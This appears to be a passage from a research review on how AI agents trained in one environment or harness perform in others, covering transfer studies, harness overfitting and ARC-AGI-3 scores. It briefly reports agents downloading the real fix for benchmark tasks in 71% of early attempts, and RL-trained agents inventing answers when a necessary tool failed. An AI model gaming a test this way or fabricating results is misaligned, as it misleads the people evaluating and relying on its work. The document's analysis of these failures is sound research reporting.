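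Training in a second environment also added little to the agent's scores in environments it had never trained in. After two environments, the average gain over the untrained model in the remaining three was 3.8 points, compared with 3.4 after one. Results varied widely between pairs. An agent trained in ALFWorld and then SearchQA scored 53.04 on WebShop, higher than after training in either alone, but training in ALFWorld and then WebShop lowered the BabyAI score from 67.00 to 49.65.

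The order of the training environments also mattered, but no order was best in every test environment. The agent scored higher on TextCraft (40.63 against 25.00) and ALFWorld (24.06 against 14.06) when it trained on BabyAI before SearchQA rather than after. On WebShop, it scored higher when it trained on BabyAI last (44.36 against 33.71).

Xi and colleagues also trained one agent on a mix of tasks from all five environments, and others on the five environments in sequence. The two approaches ended with similar scores, although agents trained in sequence lost more of their skill in ALFWorld and SearchQA. Both are good ways to make an agent competent in five known environments, but this experiment didn't test the agents in an environment they hadn't trained on.

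### How the agents failed

Xi and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to sort the failed attempts into eight types of error. In WebShop, "state or memory inconsistency" accounted for 4.3% of the errors by agents trained there and 21.9% of those by agents trained elsewhere. This category covers agents that contradict themselves, forget earlier results or repeat finished steps. Agents trained elsewhere also failed far more often, so the relative difference in the number of these errors was even larger than the difference in their share.

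The untrained model also had trouble extracting information from WebShop's long pages, so these agents' confusion may be a weakness they already had rather than a result of training in other environments.

Other errors were also common in environments the agents had trained in. In SearchQA, guessing or inventing an answer instead of searching made up 23.8% of errors by agents trained there and 21.2% of errors by agents that weren't. "Confirmation bias", where an agent becomes sure of an answer and stops checking it, exceeded 10% in every setting.

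Agents trained in other environments were also poor at revising failed searches. In one SearchQA example, an agent trained in ALFWorld repeated nearly the same search and got the same results until it failed. The agent trained in SearchQA also searched unsuccessfully at first, but it made its queries more specific and found the answer.

### Which environments teach skills that transfer?

Liu and colleagues asked what makes one training environment better than another at helping an agent work in other environments. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck. The model could do almost nothing in WebShop or SciWorld at first, so they prepared two starting versions. They trained one with a little RL in WebShop, and the other with SFT on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and on the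 model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop.

This table shows success rates in per cent for the version with SFT, averaged over late stages of training and three repetitions. The gain in the training environment is in percentage points. The last two columns are the researchers' measures of the training environment.

| RL in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld | Gain in own environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt |
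|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 | | | |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | – | 20.2 | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | – | 13.0 | 35.7 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | – | 9.0 | 13.8 | 28.7 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | – | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 60.6 | 1,572 | 42.0 |

All 12 success rates in environments where the agent had no RL training were lower than before RL. With the other starting version of the agent, four of six were lower. When Liu and colleagues say that one environment leads to better generalisation than another, they mean that the agent's success rates in other environments fell less after training in it.

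Xi and colleagues mostly found small gains where Liu and colleagues found losses, even for the same pair of environments. Training in ALFWorld raised the WebShop score from 28.59 to 34.31 in Xi and colleagues' study, but cut the success rate from 38.3% to 30.5% in Liu and colleagues'. The studies used different base models, prompts and scoring, but the most important difference may be that both versions Liu and colleagues compared had already been trained to act in WebShop. If early training mainly teaches a model to give valid actions and keep track of a task, Xi and colleagues' agents could still gain from that, while Liu and colleagues' agents had less left to learn and could lose WebShop skills they already had.

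Liu and colleagues ranked the training environments by how well performance held up elsewhere. SciWorld came first, followed by Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld. They connect this order with two properties:

- **State information richness** is the amount of information an agent has to read at each step. They measured it as the average number of characters in a state, on the grounds that all four environments describe things concisely.
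- **Planning complexity** is the difficulty of putting together a long plan. They measured it as the average length of 128 attempts by the starting model, and counted every failure as the maximum of 50 steps.

Sokoban has long state descriptions and requires planning several moves ahead, while ALFWorld has by far the shortest states. According to Liu and colleagues, this is why training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, prepared agents better for SciWorld than training on ALFWorld, a realistic household, even though SciWorld's laboratory tasks are much more like ALFWorld's. Finding the important details in a long description and planning ahead are skills that agents can use in other environments.

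The planning measure depends mostly on how often the model fails, because failures count as 50 steps. If success rates in those attempts were close to those in the table, the model's successful Sokoban solutions took only about 7 steps, compared with about 13 in ALFWorld. Sokoban counts as "complex" on this measure because the model usually fails. The difference between 42.0 and 44.0 steps is also only about one standard error, with 128 attempts in each environment.

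Four environments are also very few for finding correlations. They can be ranked in 24 ways, so a property with no influence would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching the observed ranking, and testing several properties makes a match more likely. Neither of the two properties matches the ranking exactly. The gain in the training environment matches it better than either of them, since agents that learned less there generally lost less elsewhere. ALFWorld may have done the most harm simply because the model had changed the most.

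Liu and colleagues tested this possibility by training longer in Sokoban, until the gain there reached 68.4 points. WebShop success stayed at 36.9%, well above the 30.5% after training in ALFWorld, so the size of the gain can't explain everything. But SciWorld success fell to 9.7%, about the same as the 10.0% after ALFWorld, so Sokoban lost its surprising advantage there. They call their evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

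### Irrelevant detail, warm-up and written reasoning

An experiment that changes only one property of the environment is more convincing than a ranking. Liu and colleagues added irrelevant information to the states in half of the training attempts. For instance, if the task was to slice an apple, the description might add that the wall was blue. The goal, actions and rewards stayed the same.

Across both starting versions, success in the other environments rose in 11 of 15 comparisons, and the average change over all 15 was a gain of 2.8 points. Adding detail to Sokoban produced the largest gain, raising WebShop success from 15.0% to 24.8%. The method limited the damage from RL, but only one of the 15 results was higher than before RL. These results don't show that the richer information caused the gains. The agent may instead have learned to ignore distractions or become used to longer inputs.

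The researchers also suggest placing a monitor in an ALFWorld room and showing a random WebShop page on it. An agent trained this way would have read WebShop pages, so WebShop would no longer be a completely unfamiliar test.

RL harmed performance less in environments that an earlier SFT warm-up had covered. After RL in Sokoban, WebShop success fell from 34.4% to 15.0% without this warm-up and from 38.3% to 34.0% with it. The WebShop warm-up examples were the model's own attempts, including unsuccessful ones, so the model may have benefited more from repeated exposure to the environment than from seeing good solutions.

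Sokoban was the only environment that the warm-up left out. After RL in WebShop, the success rate in Sokoban rose from 12.5% to 12.8% without the warm-up and fell from 14.1% to 9.0% with it. The pattern was the same after RL in ALFWorld. One environment is weak evidence that warm-ups generally make skills they don't cover easier to lose.

Writing out reasoning before each action had a larger effect. An agent that started from the version with SFT and trained in ALFWorld had a WebShop success rate of 30.5% with reasoning and 1.0% without. In ALFWorld itself, though, the agent that started from the other version did slightly better without reasoning (77.0%) than with it (73.0%). Liu and colleagues infer that an agent can learn shortcuts that work without reasoning in one environment but fail in others.

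Agents trained in WebShop, however, did better in Sokoban without reasoning. The comparison switched reasoning off in both training and testing, so part of the loss may come from acting in a new environment without reasoning, regardless of how the agent was trained. The raw success rates are safer to use than the published percentage changes, because some of those are falls of more than 100%, which is impossible for a success rate.

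### Changing one part of an environment at a time

Moving an agent from ALFWorld to WebShop changes nearly everything at once. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead built an environment whose parts they could change separately. The agent uses 12 tools to answer questions about places in Beijing. The names and phone numbers are random, so the agent can't rely on memory. To locate a place from its phone number, for example, it first looks up the name and then uses the name to get the coordinates.

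They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 6,050 tasks, once with SFT and once with RL, until each version did well on unchanged tasks. Then they changed four things:

- the user's request, by making it vague or burying it in irrelevant background;
- the tools, through new names, new rules or a new order of use;
- the observations, through a new format, error messages, empty results or instructions to use another tool;
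- the whole domain, by moving to medical registration while keeping the same sequence of steps.

Both versions handled superficial format changes, such as a result given in a table instead of the usual structured text. The SFT version lost accuracy under almost all the other changes, including the new domain. The RL version lost less, mainly when requests were altered or tools had to be used in the reverse order. Both versions often kept to the old order even though the documentation stated the new one.

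The table shows four of the hardest tests. The first three rows give the change in accuracy compared with unchanged tasks, in percentage points. In the last row, the only correct response is to say that the task can't be done.

| Test | Before training | After SFT | After SFT with altered examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool keeps its familiar name, but its description forbids its use | −29.8 | −50.4 | −4.1 |
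| A result directs the agent to another tool | −8.5 | −45.3 | −5.3 |
| Tools must be used in the reverse order | −8.5 | −28.0 | −9.8 |
| A necessary tool fails for good: share of refusals | 12.2% | 0.2% | 99.6% |

A model that solves fewer of the original tasks has less accuracy to lose, so the untrained model's smaller losses don't make it the better agent. The refusal rate doesn't have this problem, and SFT clearly made it worse. Lv and colleagues say robustness declines with further training, but in these tests the SFT version's losses were largest at the earliest point they measured, after 200 of 800 steps.

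When a necessary tool failed, the two trained versions made different mistakes. The SFT version typically treated the error message as a normal result and gave an unsupported answer. The RL version usually recognised that the tool was unavailable but made up an answer. Training had rewarded it for correct answers in the right format, and every training task had an answer, so it had no reason to learn to refuse.

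For the last column of the table, Lv and colleagues altered 30% of the SFT examples. Some now contained unexpected results followed by a sensible correction, some ended in a refusal after a fatal error, and some used different tool names and descriptions. Training on these examples removed most of the losses. The agent still solved most of the solvable tasks, so the change didn't make it refuse indiscriminately.

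Agents trained on one kind of altered example mostly improved on the matching test. Those trained only on unexpected results lost 3.2 points from redirection, but their refusal rate was 1.7%. Those trained only on fatal errors had a refusal rate of 99.2%, but still lost 36.5 points from redirection. The altered examples seem to have widened the training distribution much more than they taught a general ability to handle surprises. Training on new names and descriptions was a partial exception, since it also reduced the loss from reversed tools from 28.0 to 10.6 points. Lv and colleagues tried altered examples only with SFT, so we don't know whether RL would benefit as much.

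### A computer as the common environment

A developer can also avoid some of these changes by giving the agent one environment that suits many tasks. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with LLM-in-Sandbox, a virtual computer where the model can run commands, edit files and install software. They used RL to train two models on ordinary reading tasks based on sources such as encyclopedias, fiction and news. They stored the documents as files, often among irrelevant ones, so the model had to find what it needed.

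These are the percentage scores in the virtual computer before and after training. Qwen3-Coder has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token.

| Test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 32.5 → 53.3 | 41.5 → 42.7 |
| Physics | 25.6 → 30.3 | 28.9 → 29.3 |
| Chemistry | 49.3 → 63.3 | 54.0 → 56.7 |
| Biomedicine | 9.4 → 13.2 | 18.2 → 17.6 |
| Long documents | 10.5 → 17.6 | 23.9 → 36.1 |
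| Instruction following | 29.0 → 38.7 | 40.3 → 38.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 11.2 → 12.8 | 45.0 → 48.0 |

The smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved on every test, although none of them was part of its training. Some of this improvement only made up for how poorly it had used the computer before training. In mathematics, it had scored 46.0% without the computer and only 32.5% with it, because it worked aimlessly for an average of 24 turns and made little use of the tools. After training, it took seven turns and scored 53.3%, which was about 21 points above its original score with the computer but only about 7 points above its original score without it.

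Training Qwen3-4B on the same reading tasks without the virtual computer raised its mathematics score when using the computer by only 0.6 points, so the model needed practice with the computer itself. Training with the computer also improved the model's answers when it had no computer, for example from 46.0% to 51.0% in mathematics. Cheng and colleagues found that the model checked its work more often in these answers, and they think it carried the habit over from using the computer.

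Qwen3-Coder could already use a computer and gained much less. Its only large improvement was on long documents, the test most like its training. On the other five tests outside programming, its average gain was 0.3 points.

These tests all changed the subject but kept the same basic tools. The results show that practice in a general-purpose environment can help with many kinds of task, but not that agents can learn to work in a new environment. For the shopping agent, the nearest equivalent would be a shop it could operate through familiar files and commands. A shop with its own pages and buttons would still be new to the agent, as would a different harness.

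### What about larger models?

The models trained in these four studies have between 3 and 30 billion parameters, and most have 8 billion or fewer. A larger model may have more general skills to draw on, or its wider pretraining may leave fewer environments unfamiliar. The effect of size was inconsistent even within Xi and colleagues' study. The 3-billion-parameter model gained an average of 3.32 points outside its training environment and the 7-billion-parameter model gained 3.44, but the two often gained and lost in different environments.

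Cheng and colleagues also tested larger models in the virtual computer, without training them. Access to it raised GPT-5's mathematics score from 87.8% to 97.9% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 89.8% to 97.7%, but GPT-5's biomedicine score fell from 55.8% to 49.0%. These models could use the environment without further training by the researchers, but their developers may well have trained them in similar ones. To measure transfer as with the small models, researchers would have to train a large model in a known environment and compare its scores elsewhere before and after training.

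## Does an agent's skill depend on the software it was trained with?

An agent's harness can change even when its task and environment stay the same. Programming agents are a good way to test how much the change matters, because developers run the same models on the same tasks in many different harnesses.

### One bug in two harnesses

Suppose an agent has to fix a function that crashes when it receives an empty list. The table shows how the minimal harness mini-SWE-agent and Anthropic's commercial harness Claude Code would handle the job. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared these two harnesses, among others.

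| What the harness decides | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| How the model changes the file | It writes a shell command | It can call an editing tool and fill in the tool's fields |
| Instructions and tool definitions sent at every step | About 800 tokens | About 16,600 tokens |
| What happens when the history grows too long | The attempt ends | The harness condenses the history and carries on |

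The harness also affects when the model stops. If a reply reaches the length limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, while OpenCode, an open-source harness, does not. Some harnesses tell the model to run tests before it submits a fix. Even when the bug to fix is the same, the model receives different text and has to write its actions differently in each harness.

### Three kinds of overfitting

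A model overfits to a harness when it learns habits that work only there. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), about a programming model from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, distinguishes three kinds:

- **Format overfitting** ties the model to one way of writing actions. A model that has always filled in the fields of an editing tool may write commands that another harness can't read.
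- **Context-structure overfitting** ties it to one arrangement of the history. A model used to seeing every earlier error message in full may lose track when a harness replaces them with a summary.
- **Control-flow overfitting** makes it rely on the harness to say when to plan, review or stop. Without a reminder, the model may submit a fix it has not tested.

Kuaishou gives no failure rates for the three kinds, but there is other evidence of harness overfitting. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, 2026) studied open models fine-tuned on records of agents working in OpenHands, the source of nearly all public training data of this kind. The models did well in OpenHands and much worse in other harnesses. Their base models showed no such difference, so the fine-tuning probably caused it. Liu and Han cite losses of up to 29 points from this work.

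To address this, Kuaishou varied the harness during training. It rewrote tool names, argument conventions, output formats and prompts without changing what the tools did, and added faults such as missing software and cut-off output. During RL, the model worked in mini-SWE-agent, Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw, OpenHands and other harnesses, which differed in how they formatted actions, shortened the history and guided the model.

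The published results don't show how much training in several harnesses helped. KAT-Coder-V2.5 scored 65.2% on SWE-bench Pro, second to Claude Opus 4.8's 69.2% among the five models compared. These results come from the developer, Kuaishou, which ran its main tests in Claude Code, one of the training harnesses, so a model that had overfitted to Claude Code could also have scored well. To measure the benefit, Kuaishou would need to train a second version in only one harness and test both versions in a harness that neither was trained in.

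How well an agent's skill transfers to other harnesses may depend on what its training examples teach, as well as on how many harnesses they come from. Thangarajah fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples that emphasised planning, all collected in a single harness, and the model improved consistently in others.

### Training a model and its harness together

A developer who controls the harness can also adapt it to the model. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) did this with a method called HarnessAdapt-RL. They started with Qwen3.5-9B in a plain harness based on mini-SWE-agent and trained it on 1,058 programming tasks.

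During RL, two stronger models studied the attempts of the model being trained. One wrote advice for individual tasks that explained why a repair strategy applied but did not give the code. The other proposed new tools and hooks, which are software that sends the model a message when a certain event occurs. The researchers kept a proposal if it raised either the success rate or the share of attempts that RL could learn from, without lowering the other.

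The early tools limited how much text each search returned and made editing more reliable. Later, the model began to run fewer tests despite reminders, so the tool that prepared its fix for submission began running the relevant tests automatically. A hook reported any failures.

The table shows single-attempt accuracy in per cent, averaged over three evaluations. SWE-bench Multilingual extends the original Python benchmark to other programming languages. None of the models received written advice during these tests.

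| Training and test harness | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, plain harness | 42.2 | 19.3 | 31.8 |
| Ordinary RL, plain harness | 47.8 | 24.7 | 33.3 |
| Ordinary RL, OpenHands | 51.4 | 33.3 | 32.3 |
| HarnessAdapt-RL, evolved harness | 57.6 | 37.3 | 39.7 |
| HarnessAdapt-RL, tested in the plain harness | 52.8 | 29.6 | 35.0 |

HarnessAdapt-RL beat ordinary RL in the plain harness by 9.8, 12.6 and 6.4 points. Without the evolved tools and hooks, the same model lost 4.8, 7.7 and 4.7 points. About half of the gain on Verified and nearly three-quarters of the gain on Pro therefore depended on keeping those tools and hooks.

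The written advice had a more lasting effect, but only when the model still had to work out the code itself. Another version, given hints with concrete code changes, succeeded more often in training but averaged 32.7% over the three benchmarks without them, compared with 35.3% after ordinary RL. The hints had let it skip much of the work of finding the fault and deciding what to change.

Tang and colleagues trained each version only once, so another training run could give different gains. Their method also had help from much stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, while ordinary RL did not. The model may have scored lower without the tools because they are good enough to help any model, or because it had learned to depend on them. Its scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

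### Do automatically improved harnesses work on new tasks?

Developers can also improve a harness without training the model. In harness evolution, an agent attempts some tasks, a second agent studies the results and edits the harness, and the process repeats. The edits can overfit to those tasks too. For example, an instruction that helps with one benchmark's typical bugs may be useless or harmful elsewhere.

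Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested one such method on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. When the method used all the tasks and their tests, average single-attempt accuracy over three models rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. At least one attempt succeeded on 79.0% of tasks across the five rounds of evolution, compared with 82.0% for five independent attempts with the original harness, so most of the apparent benefit came from having more attempts.

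They then evolved the harness on 45 tasks, used ten more to choose the best version, and tested it on the remaining 34. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate rose from 63.3% to 64.5%, GPT-5.4's stayed at 72.1%, and GPT-5.4 mini's fell from 54.4% to 53.0%. With two runs of 34 tasks, the changes for Opus and GPT-5.4 mini each amount to about one success in 68 attempts.

Such a small test can't rule out a useful gain. Liu and Han calculate that comparing two single runs on 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. There may also have been little to improve in the starting harness, since Wang and colleagues suggest that a shell is enough for most Terminal-Bench tasks the models can solve. Evolving the harness helped considerably in games from ARC-AGI-3, where the choice of harness affects scores much more. But the harness was revised separately for each game, so these gains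 don't show that an evolved harness would help in new games.

Two other studies report that evolved harnesses do transfer, but they tested different kinds of transfer:

| Study | Tasks used for evolution | Test tasks | Starting harness | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 45 from Terminal-Bench 2.1, plus 10 to choose a version | 34 others from Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Minimal | −1.4 to +1.2 |
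| HarnessCompass | 50 from SWE-bench Verified | 450 others from SWE-bench Verified | Minimal | +8.8 with GPT-5.4 |
| TransHarness | 100 from SWE-bench Pro | 113 from DeepSWE v1.1 and 89 from Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Minimal and mature | +1.1 to +7.9 |

*Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes HarnessCompass, a method that rejects any harness edit that mentions a particular task, test or piece of project code. With GPT-5.4, it raised accuracy on the 450 unseen tasks from 51.6% to 60.4%, compared with 54.7% for an older evolution method. The finished harness, unchanged, also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on the same tasks from 70.2% to 73.6%, so the edits helped a model other than GPT-5.4.

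The rule against task-specific edits accounted for much of the improvement. With that rule alone, GPT-5.4 scored 62.0% on the 50 evolution tasks and 58.4% on the unseen ones. Adding the agent's own reports of problems with the harness raised the score on the evolution tasks to 66.0% but lowered the score on the unseen tasks to 55.8%, as one would expect from overfitting. Merging edits more selectively then raised the unseen-task score to 60.4%.

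The 8.8-point gain is large for a test of 450 tasks, but the tasks were split at random, so the evolution and test tasks came from the same 12 Python projects. Django alone supplied 231 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The researchers also started with only a shell and turned off the models' extended reasoning, which left plenty of room to improve. The result is good evidence of transfer to new tasks from familiar projects, but it doesn't show that the harness would help elsewhere or improve on a mature product.

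*TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test. It compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, then used the differences to write rules for particular situations. For example, when the tests pass, a rule may be to check that they cover every requirement. The rules were fixed before being tested on the other two benchmarks, and DeepSWE shared no code repositories with the tasks used to develop them.

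Scores improved in all 12 combinations of three models, two harnesses per model and two benchmarks, by an average of 3.5 points. The individual gains are much less certain. The study's two highest scores came with gains of 3.2 points on DeepSWE (95% CI −2.4 to 8.8) and 5.6 points on Terminal-Bench (95% CI −1.1 to 12.4), and both intervals include zero. The consistent improvement is stronger evidence than either of these gains, although the 12 results are not independent because they share models and tasks.

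Improving a strong agent is difficult because new advice can spoil attempts that would have succeeded. If the original success rate is $p_0$, the new harness rescues a share $r$ of the failures and breaks a share $q$ of the successes, the change is

$$\Delta = (1-p_0)\,r - p_0\,q$$

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 73.2% of DeepSWE tasks in a minimal harness ($p_0$). TransHarness turned nearly half of the failures into successes, adding 13.0 points, but turned about 13% of the successes into failures, subtracting 9.7. Self-Harness, a rival method, fixed slightly more failures but lost so many successes that its net gain was 0.3 points. Meta-Harness, another rival, gained 2.0 points on the evolution tasks and lost 4.1 on DeepSWE. Some of these changes in outcome must be due to chance, since agents often get different results when they repeat a task under the same conditions.

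The number of evolution tasks may help explain why the studies disagree. TransHarness lowered the DeepSWE score by 3.2 points with 25 tasks and by 2.4 with 50, but raised it by 1.2 with 75 and by 3.2 with 100. Wang and colleagues used only 45. HarnessCompass succeeded with 50, but its test tasks were much more similar to its evolution tasks. None of the three studies used a test set that was both clearly different from the evolution tasks and large enough to measure a gain of a few points precisely.

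### What a crossed test can separate

A score for one model in one harness reflects the model's skill, the quality of the harness and how well the two fit together. Researchers can separate these by testing every model in every harness.

Tang and colleagues ran a small test of this kind. Their second model had received the same type of written advice as the HarnessAdapt-RL model but had trained only in the plain harness. These are the two models' scores on SWE-bench Multilingual, in per cent, with differences in points:

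| | Tested in the plain harness | Tested in the evolved harness | Gain from the evolved harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in the plain harness | 28.0 | 33.3 | 5.3 |
| Trained with the evolving harness | 29.6 | 37.3 | 7.7 |
| Gain from the second kind of training | 1.6 | 4.0 | 2.4 |

Removing the evolved harness lowered the score of the model trained with it by 7.7 points. Adding the harness raised the score of a model that had never used it by 5.3 points, so most of the 7.7-point loss comes from losing useful tools. The remaining 2.4 points, called the interaction, measure how much more the harness helped the model trained with it. The interaction was similar in size on the other two benchmarks and statistically significant when the researchers combined all three.

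These results show no sign of harmful overfitting. The model scored 29.6% in the plain harness, and its score should have been below 28.0% if training with the evolving harness had damaged its ability to work without it. The models that Thangarajah studied, by contrast, did much worse outside their training harness.

Liu and Han ran a much larger crossed test with seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode), mainly on SWE-bench Verified. They blocked internet access after finding that DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the real fix in 71% of early attempts. On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating runs with nothing changed flipped a median of 13% of outcomes between success and failure. Switching harness flipped the same share, while switching model flipped 26%.

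No harness was consistently best, and models had no clear advantage in their own developer's harness. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On 391 other tasks, it scored about two points higher in Claude Code, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 hard tasks in DeepSeek's harness and between 19 and 23 in the other three.

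These results suggest that overfitting to one harness is not a large problem for the models tested. Their developers may have trained them in several harnesses, including these, so the results don't show how the models would perform in an unfamiliar one.

A ranking of harnesses based on one model can be wrong for another. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on a larger set of 445 tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, although its scores in those two harnesses differed by less than two points on the larger set.

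Such an interaction may have a cause other than training. In OpenCode, 34 of Qwen's attempts ended when a reply reached the length limit, and 33 of those failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit and reran the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. This suggests that the limit was partly responsible, though the increase was not statistically significant. A crossed test can find a bad match, but attributing it to training requires models whose training harnesses are known and a check for simpler causes such as a length limit.

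## What do the ARC-AGI-3 results show about unfamiliar environments?

Most of the agents described so far were told what to do, even when the shop or the harness was new to them. In ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small video games, an agent is told neither the rules nor the goal of a game and has to work out both by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, released the collection in March 2026.

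### The games

The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games. On each turn the agent receives a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. It then presses one of up to five keys, undoes its last move or clicks on a cell. The available actions and their effects differ from game to game. Nothing changes until the agent acts, so quick reactions don't help. For the official scores, the prompt tells the model only that it is playing a game, that it should win and how to send its moves.

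Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go", so that a model's knowledge of the world would help as little as possible. They also checked that the games differed from one another, and considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

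The foundation published 25 of the games. It uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test models that run on their developers' servers, and keeps the last 55 for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics.

The foundation introduced this separation because the private items in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, its earlier sets of grid puzzles, closely resembled the public ones. A developer could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the correct ones. The foundation believes that frontier models did train on such data, whether or not their developers intended it. It reports that Gemini 3's reasoning on one puzzle used the benchmark's own numbering of colours, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt had not mentioned it. This is good evidence that the model had trained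 on ARC material, but not of how much that training raised its score.

### How the score works

About ten members of the public tried each game, once and without instructions. A game qualified only if at least two of them completed it. For each level, the foundation originally took the second-best of these first-time players as the human baseline. If that person needed $h$ actions and the AI needed $a$, the AI's score for the level was

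$$S = \min\left(1, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If the person completed a level in 10 actions, an AI scores 100% for completing it in 10, 25% for 20 and 4% for 50. Only moves in the game count as actions, so reasoning between moves doesn't lower the score. To save money, the foundation stops an official run when the AI has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so 4% is the lowest possible score for a completed level.

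Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the levels have weights of 1 to 5, so the last is worth a third of the total and an agent that completes only the first four can't score above 66.7%.

ARC Prize changed the human baseline on 14 April 2026, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The baseline is now the median result among players who completed the level. An AI that beats it can score up to 115% on that level, but the score for a whole game is capped at 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the old baseline rewarded luck. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could rule out the best result, however well someone played afterwards.

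The foundation often says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people completed each one. The typical person did much worse. In ARC Prize's published data for the 25 public games, players completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two of 14 finished another, BP35. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would score about 48% on the public games.

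A forum post by momom2 argues that the metric guarantees high human scores, penalises anything below them and can't measure superhuman play, which makes it almost a test of whether an AI matches the best human. The post is right that human scores are bound to be high, since people who fail a level don't affect its baseline. But AIs are no longer compared with the best human, because the baseline is now the median of those who succeeded. The score falls steeply with extra actions, though an AI that takes one and a half times as many as the human baseline still gets 44%.

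### From below 1% to nearly full marks

This table shows how the scores rose during 2026. The Standard harness is the foundation's basic set-up, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own method of preserving the model's reasoning.

| Reported in | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
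| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The scores up to September are for the semi-private games. The Opus 4.8 figure comes from Backlist's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a repost of the foundation's announcement. The December figures come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a press report on the results the foundation released on 4 December. Faisal does not say which set of games these figures cover.

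Because the score combines completion with efficiency, models that play very differently can get the same score. Opus 5 could have scored 30.2% by finishing every level with about 1.8 times as many actions as the human baseline, or by matching the baseline on 30% of the games and failing the rest completely. Its results on the public games look more like the second pattern. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model completed five public games that no model had beaten before. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it played four of them at or above human level. Only six of the 25 public games had been solved by then.

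ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra beat the median player on 96% of levels. If that figure covers every level, it must come from runs with the Provider Adapter, because a model that did so well in the Standard harness would have scored far above the 62.7% Astra got there. Even 62.7% is probably higher than the average tester would score. OpenAI estimates the average tester's score on the public games at 48%, and the private games are harder for people too.

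### Why preserving the reasoning matters so much

In the Standard harness, an agent can see its earlier moves and the notes that went with them, but not the private reasoning that led to them. If it discovers on its fifth move that one key swaps two colours but doesn't write this in its reply, it loses the discovery and may have to work out the game again on the sixth.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identified this as one of two causes of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The other was that the harness dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model lost the record of its early moves as well. OpenAI ran the games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One retained the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on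 the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two scores come from different games. Opus 5 was scored on the harder, semi-private set, where Sol scored only 7.8%. If the settings had nearly tripled that score too, Sol would have reached about 22%. Opus 5 might also have scored higher with settings chosen by Anthropic.

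Results for Astra at different levels of reasoning effort, all on the semi-private games, support OpenAI's explanation:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.7% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

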